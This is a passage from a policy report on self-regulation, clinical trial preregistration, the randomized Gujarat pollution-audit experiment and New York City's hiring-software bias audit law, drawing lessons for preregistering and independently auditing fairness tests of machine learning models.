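Many scientists regard Asilomar as proof that researchers can regulate themselves. Berg wrote in 2008 that it allowed geneticists to "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Geneticists did stop some of their own experiments without a legal order, before anyone was harmed. By 1983, after more than ten years of experiments in thousands of laboratories, nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

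That safety record is weak evidence that the rules worked, because the organisms may have been harmless anyway. The voluntary stage was brief, and the system scientists had started soon needed a funder that could enforce it. Fredrickson writes that by spring 1976 the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". This was one reason NIH issued its guidelines before finishing an environmental impact statement, despite the risk of a lawsuit.

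*CRISPR Democracy*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* essay on gene editing, is more critical. It argues that the scientists reduced the subject to the risks they knew best, excluded ethics and biosecurity from the agenda, and used self-regulation to avoid legislation. It quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The second sentence is an exaggeration, since journalists were in the room.

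The criticism that the meeting's agenda was narrow is well supported. At a reunion 25 years later, participants concluded that the meeting had succeeded only because its organisers limited it to safety. The organisers had a practical reason for doing so, since 150 people were unlikely to settle the ethics of genetic engineering in a few days. The Cambridge board had months and still declared the "philosophical issues" outside its remit, although the city had asked it only about public health.

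But the Asilomar meeting did not consider how to release modified organisms safely, and genetically modified crops later caused bitter disputes about the environment, patents and farmers' livelihoods. The geneticist George Church told The Harvard Crimson that the early debate was almost entirely about accidents and did not cover bioterrorism.

Most of the evidence that scientists wanted to avoid legislation comes from 1977, when Congress was considering at least 12 bills. NIH invited leading scientists to read extracts that included heavy penalties. Scientists and their organisations then lobbied against the bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The motive is harder to establish for 1975. The participants had heard warnings about the consequences of an accident, but the 1974 signatories had also asked a government agency to draw up guidelines. Perhaps they expected a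 committee of fellow scientists to be easier to work with than a law.

A later meeting at Asilomar, in 2025, included a wider range of people. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports that 300 participants from 25 countries and many disciplines met to discuss new challenges.

### Companies outside the rules

Because Congress passed no law, the NIH guidelines had no legal effect on private research. From 1980 companies could voluntarily register their experiments with NIH, and many sent it information. Scheffler writes that commercial work soon accounted for at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA, so a system designed for grant holders did not cover most of it.

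A funding condition is strongest when researchers depend on one public funder. Machine learning has no funder as dominant as NIH, and companies pay for much of the leading work, so a similar condition would reach less of the field.

Some local governments regulated the companies. A few Californian firms chose towns with looser rules, but Biogen settled in Cambridge, partly to be near Harvard and MIT and partly because the political battle there was over. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up a site in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 residents gathered to discuss it and the city considered a ban. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but objected to having its permit reviewed every year. In 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, and city officials questioned the company's president.

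City officials had interests too. Vellucci, who had once led the opposition, privately told the head of the Genetics Institute to expect harsh criticism at the public hearing, but said he wanted the company in Cambridge for its jobs and taxes. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules. Many of the later rules were meant to attract biotechnology firms by giving them predictable conditions.

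### The system in 2025 and 2026

NIH has made its oversight more public. In March 2025 it required institutions to publish the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held from June on, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). That September it began a wider review of its biosafety rules.

The resulting draft policy, published on 19 August in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would replace the guidelines. It would cover research with natural germs and toxins as well as modified organisms, but would exclude genetically modified plants, which the current guidelines cover. Local committees would need at least five members, including two from outside the institution. Members could not vote on their own projects or any in which they had a conflict of interest.

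The draft would also let one member or a small group approve certain lower-risk experiments, which the current guidelines do not permit (NIH, 2026). This would save time, but the outside members might hear of an experiment only after it had been approved.

Institutions would have to post accident reports on their websites. The public can currently get these reports through freedom of information requests. A new centre would collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these confidential reports to punish an institution unless an organism had escaped into the environment or infected someone. Institutions may report mistakes more honestly under these terms, but the public would not learn which institution had made them.

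A separate White House policy of July 2026 restricts some research instead of only requiring containment. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that the policy covers some international projects and "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make germs more harmful.

Comments on NIH's draft closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Institutions that broke it could lose their funding. It would cover all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, even projects funded by others, but would remain voluntary for companies and other institutions that receive none.

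## Clinical trial registration: fixing the outcome measure in advance

NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA because scientists needed its grants. Researchers also need journals, and in 2004 the editors of 11 medical journals used that dependence to address a problem in clinical trials. Doctors testing a treatment could look at all their results and then decide which one to present as the main finding, much as machine learning researchers can choose their own fairness metric. The editors announced they would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time they began enrolling patients.

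### How outcome switching works

A clinical trial usually compares patients who receive a treatment with others who receive a placebo or a different treatment. Its outcomes are what researchers measure in both groups, such as blood pressure, strokes or deaths. Before the trial starts, the researchers should name a primary outcome, which they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and list the others as secondary. Outcome switching means departing from this plan without telling readers, for example by presenting a successful secondary outcome as the primary one.

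Suppose a team tests a heart drug that has no effect at all. It plans to count heart attacks but also records 11 other outcomes. If the 12 outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 by luck, calculated as for p-hacking, is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, or 46%.

Some of these chance results would make the drug look harmful. Each of the 12 outcomes has only a 2.5% chance of favouring the drug by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%. If the stroke result happens to favour the drug, the team can write a paper about preventing strokes in which every number is correct.

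The outcomes of a real trial overlap, since heart attacks often cause deaths, and this makes a lucky result somewhat less likely. But a team that can choose its outcome after the trial can also combine several outcomes into one, or pick the month with the largest difference. A dated public entry naming heart attacks as the primary outcome doesn't prevent this, but anyone who compares it with the paper can see if the outcome was changed.

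### The editors' rule and the law

The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, is older than the editors' rule. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, trace it to a 1997 law on studies of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. But in 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) observed that registration was still largely voluntary and registries contained only a small proportion of trials. Its rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September to register. Drazen, Frizelle and colleagues (2005) restated the rule for the committee and explained how journals would treat trials already under way. Because 11 journals adopted the rule together, a team rejected by one of them for not registering could not simply submit to another.

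In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices, and required researchers to post their results in the registry. Results are due within a year of the trial's primary completion, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). Researchers do not have to post results for the earliest drug trials or feasibility studies of devices. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* says the law effectively came into force only for trials with results due after January 2018.

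Under these rules, researchers still choose the outcome and measure it, but they can no longer change it without leaving a record. Journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can penalise researchers and companies that do not register a trial or post its results.

### Penalties that nobody has paid

The FDA first sends a pre-notice inviting the recipient to correct a possible violation. If a further review confirms the violation, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. Anyone who does not correct the violation within 30 days of that notice may face a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) lists criminal action and the loss of government grants among the other possible penalties.

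The FDA has hardly used these powers. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices between 2013 and April 2026. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on noncompliance also listed eight notices, and no fines. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reported that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

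The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA for much tougher enforcement. The group wanted at least 250 pre-notices a year, more than the agency has sent in 13 years, and fines for those who ignored formal notices (FDA, 2024). According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion.

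FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers still had no results in the registry. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Results are often late even for newly approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit.

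*FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by TranspariMED, another campaign group, cites an independent tracker's lower figure of 21.5% for missing results. TranspariMED blames a badly written law that requires officials to search each trial's files to find out whether the law applies to it.

Critics disagree about whether the reminders will help. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects them to produce hundreds of missing results, as similar messages did in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the FDA to "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines. A reminder may well be enough for an academic who saw no career benefit in reporting a failed trial, but a company with a bad result to hide has little reason to respond when nobody has ever paid a fine.

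Even if this law were perfectly enforced, researchers could post all their results in the registry and still emphasise a different outcome in their paper, so journals have to catch that.

### Whether journals check

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether published trials report the outcomes they specified in advance. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change an outcome if their paper declares and explains the change. For each trial, the team compared the paper with a plan dated before the trial began or, if they could find none, with the registry entry.

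The COMPare study found undeclared discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes in 58 of the 67 trials it checked (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that were not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

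| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the plan. The comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at both the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although the 35 trials from the two journals contained 116 undeclared new outcomes. *JAMA*'s editors added that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people overseeing the registries.

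The editors of *Annals* argued more convincingly that planned outcomes can turn out to be badly chosen, that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues answered that CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them. Their answer seems right, because an honest reason for changing an outcome doesn't justify hiding the change.

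The 87% figure overstates the harm, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to count against a trial. The *Annals* editors reviewed the disputed papers and found nothing that would alter their interpretation. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, concentrated on more serious cases. In the 27 studies it covered, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that also checked the effect on statistical significance, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

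### Whether registration changed the results

Kaplan and Irvin examined whether registration affected the results of large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did.

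Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot establish the cause. They could rule out one alternative, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because about the same share of trials used placebos in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI had become more involved in designing and running trials.

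The kind of outcome changed too. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the earlier trials but only four of the later ones measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can often change more easily than it can prevent deaths. This shift explains only part of the drop, because among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, seven of 14 showed a benefit in the earlier period and one of 21 in the later one.

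The registered trials provide more direct evidence. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to pick an outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the two that succeeded on their primary outcome were among the 12. That range is close to the 57% for the earlier trials. The similarity does not prove that the earlier researchers switched outcomes, but seven of their 30 papers did not specify a primary outcome.

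The success rate is also low among very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* analysed 120 of them and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for some of the drop in the heart trials, but nobody can say how much.

### What sponsors can still choose

Companies that make drugs and devices pay for many of the trials that test them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies with others. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often.

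Outcome switching does not seem to explain this. The review found no difference in selective outcome reporting between company-funded studies and the others, and the company-funded studies were better at concealing from patients and doctors who received which treatment. One possible explanation is that companies pay for trials they expect to succeed. A company can also compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival, and the registry entry would accurately record that unfair comparison.

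More recent figures suggest that company-funded trials still tend to favour the sponsor even when their plans are public. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. The figure was 90% for trials with a publicly available protocol (the full plan) and 84% for those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Highly cited trials are probably more successful than most, so these percentages are not typical of medicine as a whole.

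### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Registration does little about a journal's preference for positive findings. Some psychology journals address this with registered reports, in which reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect any data. The journal then decides whether to accept the paper, so researchers who follow the plan don't need to search for a significant result to get published.

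Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. This gap may have more than one cause, since researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as an earlier finding they want to retest.

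Preregistration without early acceptance may do less. Psychologists compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered and found almost the same average share of positive results, 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116, which would have helped them detect real effects. The similar shares therefore do not show that preregistration failed, but they are not evidence that it stopped p-hacking.

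### Preregistering a fairness test

Machine learning researchers have tried a version of registered reports. At NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021, researchers submitted proposals without results, reviewers judged the planned experiments, and those whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments. The workshops covered machine learning in general, not just fairness. Participation was voluntary, so the resulting papers could not show what would happen if a main conference required this process for all submissions.

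Black and colleagues recommend that developers preregister the fairness tests they intend to run. Meding and Hagendorff describe how researchers in other fields register a study with a neutral party, and suggest combining this with a commitment to publish whatever the result. They think such remedies suit searches across many groups, but describe the remedies for searches across metrics as "still in their infancy".

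A registry entry for the loan model would name equalized odds as the primary metric. It would also specify the groups, the test data, the cut-off for approval and the largest gap that counts as a pass. Suppose the team allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points in true positive rates. If both rates are near 75% and each group contains n people who would repay, the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends

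1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / n)

either side of the estimate. For this to be 5 points, n must be about 576. The example at the start of this report had only 80 would-be repayers in group A and 40 in group B, which gives an interval of about 16 points either side. The two rates in that example were identical, but the test could not have ruled out a gap three times the limit. A team that has to write down its pass mark in advance is more likely to notice that its sample is too small.

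The entry would also help reviewers detect some kinds of fairness hacking. If the team later merged small groups or reported demographic parity instead, a reviewer could see the change and ask for the original result. The team could still report both results and explain the change.

### Objections from machine learning

Much machine learning research is exploratory. Researchers try an idea, see what fails and change the design, so they cannot predict the final model at the start. Preregistration would be a poor fit for that stage, but researchers can develop the model freely and then register the fairness test before running it on new data. They can also publish exploratory findings as long as they label them as exploratory.

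Registration is harder to rely on when the data are already public. When researchers register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, its results do not yet exist. A researcher who uses the public COMPAS files can quickly run many analyses, register the most flattering one and then claim to have tested it for the first time. Even an honest researcher will know from earlier papers which methods and metrics do well on those files, so the registration date proves little. Registration is only convincing if the test data are new or if someone outside the team withholds them until the plan is public.

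A large trial can take years, while a company may update a model every few weeks, so reviewing a separate plan for each update would soon cause delays. The company could instead register one standing plan and apply it to every version it releases. It would have to declare any change to the plan, as CONSORT requires for trials. The standing plan would also stop the company from choosing a new metric whenever an update scored badly on the old one.

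A team could also register several plans and mention only the one that worked. Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes for a single trial, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. A registry for fairness tests would therefore need to link all of a team's entries for the same model and require a result for each.

The leading machine learning conferences could enforce such a rule together, as the medical journals did in 2005. If the rule covered every paper that claims a model is fair, it would be easier to apply than the American law on trial results, because nobody would have to search the files to find out whether it applied. The conferences would also need people to compare each paper with its plan. Several medical journals left that comparison to their readers, even though they had the registry, the reporting standard and the power to reject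 papers.

### A registered measure can still be the wrong one

A trial can keep to its registered outcome and still miss harm to patients. Doctors had been giving certain drugs to patients after heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A trial with irregular heartbeats as its registered outcome could have reported a success without switching outcomes. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991), one of the unregistered trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, counted deaths and cardiac arrests and found that the drugs caused more of them.

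The loan team could likewise register equalized odds a year in advance and report the result faithfully, even if approval rates mattered more to some of the people affected. If the conference used registered reports, a reviewer could raise this before the test, when the team could still change its plan.

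## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a test of who pays the auditor

A team that registers its fairness test in advance still runs the test itself. It could hire an outside auditor, but the auditor would then depend on the team for the fee and for any future work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and fellow economists (2013) measured how much this dependence matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court order makes factories submit pollution readings taken by outside auditors. They changed the auditors' terms of work in a random half of the factories and compared the auditors' readings with readings taken by a second team.

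### Auditors chosen by the factory

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each plant in the category studied chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the board.

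The system had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But the board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

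The readings were also suspicious. The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of small particles and droplets in the air, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% of plants were in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of it.

Honest readings could also cluster just below the limit if plants spent just enough on cleaning to pass, or if officials set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. But when a second team measured the same pollutant at the same places, it found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. It also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, though auditors had no reason to hide those. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than taking a proper measurement.

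### What the experiment changed

The sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants entered a new system and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
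- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these "backchecks" but got no warning of the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

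To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they vary, which put all the pollutants on one scale. Then they averaged the water pollutants and the air pollutants separately:

score = (water average + air average) / 2.

A score of 0 means the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average. Since high and low errors can cancel out, an auditor could in principle score well despite two large mistakes in opposite directions.

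Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise backchecks at plants under the old system. The results did not affect anyone's pay, and the board never received them.

### More honest reports and less pollution

The table covers all pollutants at the end of the second year. The percentages are approximate because they come from regression estimates that adjust for region.

| | Old system | New system |
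| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by 81% (1 − 5.4/28.8). For particulate matter, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

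Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared the reports that each of these firms filed under the two systems, and found that the share of readings reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system. So the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had records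 of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The improvement was mostly in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, but the estimated fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was at most 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over 10 times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

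The reform's benefits probably exceeded its costs. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though they warn that the figures rely on strong assumptions.

### Which change made the difference

Plants entered the new system by random assignment, so cleaner or more honest plants could not select themselves into it. Beforehand, the two groups were similar in almost every respect the researchers checked. One exception was that 24% of plants in the new system had a bag filter, which cleans chimney gases, compared with 34% in the old. Anything else that happened in Gujarat during those two years, such as a change in fuel prices, would have affected both groups. The evidence for causation is therefore much stronger than in the before-and-after comparison of heart trials.

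About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year. This could have distorted the comparison if different kinds of plant had dropped out of each group, but the share of plants without an audit was similar across groups, and adjusting for plants' characteristics did not change the main findings.

The experiment shows that the four changes worked in combination, but not whether any one of them would have worked alone. To test every combination, the researchers would have had to split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which is too few plants per group for useful estimates. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for third-party audits of AI, summarises the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when a common fund, rather than the audited firm, paid the auditors. This summary attributes the improvement entirely to the source of payment, but the same auditors also had higher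 fees, clients who could not dismiss them and a second team checking their work.

The evidence about each part of the new system is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients had a surprise backcheck, which suggests that checking helps even when the plant pays the auditor.

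The parts of the reform probably depended on one another. An auditor whose work nobody checks can take a higher fee and still make up the readings. If plants can choose their auditor, auditors known for leniency get more business even when a central fund pays them. The source of the money may therefore matter less than whether the audited firm can withhold it, or hire someone else, after a bad report.

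### Credit ratings and financial audits

Companies that issue debt often pay the agencies that rate it. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 of the resulting conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged a complex kind of debt more accurately than the business-oriented ratings team did. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

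These studies are observational, so they provide weaker evidence about cause than the Gujarat experiment, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond Indian factories. *Outsider Oversight* also reports a 2014 finding that financial auditors tend to do worse audits when a client says it may buy other services from them, an incentive that a fixed audit fee does not remove.

The main counter-argument is that auditors need a good reputation, because their approval is worthless to clients if investors or regulators don't trust it. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat, and they accept that auditors have more to lose in a market with only a few large ones. But they point out that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

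The auditors in Gujarat were formally outsiders who worked for separate firms, held state certificates and had to rotate between clients. They still passed a large share of readings that were over the limit, so the label "third-party" is a poor guide to an audit's independence.

### What India adopted

The board reformed its audit system in 2015. According to J-PAL, new software assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor board officials can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL says the board adopted the tested reforms, but its account of the new system does not mention backchecks or accuracy bonuses, so it is unclear whether the board kept them.

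India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later found serious gaps. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 CAG report, reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Their air pollution readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors. CAG did not establish which figures were wrong, and its sample included power stations and refineries, which are very different from the plants in the experiment. The board had also not published the reports, and it was short of staff, with 223 of the board's posts abolished by the state in 2018.

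Random assignment has since become national policy. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules, in force since August 2025, also bar auditors from projects in which they have a personal, financial or professional interest. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs repeat audits where the risk is greatest, and pooled fees so that companies do not pay their auditors directly. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, promoted the audits in June 2026 as a way to fight illegal mining.

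If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, with written reasons. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this reduces the auditor to an adviser, and proposes that regulators review a random subset of audits instead. That seems better, because officials are not necessarily more accurate than auditors, and random selection would make it harder for officials to single out companies. The rules also do not require anyone to publish the audits, so outsiders cannot compare the two reports.

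### From pollution to fairness

A second team can check some fairness results, just as it can remeasure a pollutant's concentration. If an auditor reported that the loan model had equal true positive rates, a second team could repeat the test on new applicants, which would expose invented figures or a lucky split of the data. If many lenders had to keep the gap below 5 percentage points, a regulator could also look for a cluster of reported gaps just under 5. Honest lenders could produce the same cluster by adjusting their models until they barely passed, so the regulator would still need to repeat some of the tests.

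Backchecks cannot determine which metric auditors should use. If auditors could choose their own metric, paying them to agree with the second team would reward them for guessing that team's preferences. Someone with public authority would first have to set the metric, the groups and the limit. Even then, neither team could know whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans.

Standards are contested in pollution control too. India's Comptroller and Auditor General criticised the audit reports for leaving out the total amount of pollution that plants emitted, and the state government replied that its limits applied to concentrations. A large plant can meet a concentration limit and still release a lot of pollution, and even an honest auditor would have to pass it.

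In AI, the audited company sometimes helps set the standard. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring software company that helped frame the auditors' questions. A backcheck would not have fixed this, because the second team would have answered the same questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that unclear standards make AI audits especially vulnerable to companies shopping for a lenient auditor.

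A public body could appoint the auditors instead. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects this to reduce conflicts of interest but cause delays, and warns that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a government agency would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards that could work even when the company pays, such as public registers of conflicts, limits on selling other services and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company.

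Gujarat's original safeguards did not prevent false reports, though that may be because the board hardly enforced them. Rules about auditors' interests are worth having, but they do not show whether a particular audit is accurate, as repeating randomly chosen audits can. Random assignment of auditors would need some adjustment for AI, because learning how a large company's systems work takes longer than sampling a chimney. An auditor might keep the same client for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits.

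## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

Repeating an audit can show whether its figures are accurate, but someone still has to decide what auditors should measure. New York City has done so for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, employers who use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to test whether its results differ by sex, race or ethnicity. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and chose the metric. It has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

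### Which software the law covers

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) and its rules apply to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to give candidates for hiring or promotion a score, category, ranking or recommendation. This includes software that only screens applications at an early stage.

Hiring software needs an audit only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, a phrase the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined narrowly. The definition covers only employers that rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, such as an interviewer's. For example, an employer that gives the software's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit, but one that reverses those weights for the same software and never lets the score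 overrule the interviewer does not.

Under New York City's bias audit law, an employer may not use covered hiring software unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the software, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the software and which characteristics the software will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

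### The impact ratio

DCWP's metric is the impact ratio. For software that selects candidates, it is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group,

where the selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. Auditors calculate it separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These are three of the combined groups in an example from DCWP's rules:

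| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Calculating ratios for groups defined by both sex and race can reveal gaps that don't appear when sex and race are considered separately. In the same example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98, and no racial group has a ratio below 0.84.

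The 17 women in the last row are less than 1% of the 2,571 people in the example. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. This exception makes statistical sense, since selecting one more of these women would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, but it leaves the audits least informative about the smallest groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that published audits omitted 20% of the ratios under this exception, mostly for Indigenous groups.

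The impact ratio measures demographic parity. The loan model at the start of this report approves 65% of group A and 45% of group B, so group B's ratio is 45/65, or 0.69, even though the model satisfies equalized odds. A New York employer with a similar result could not report equalized odds in place of the impact ratio.

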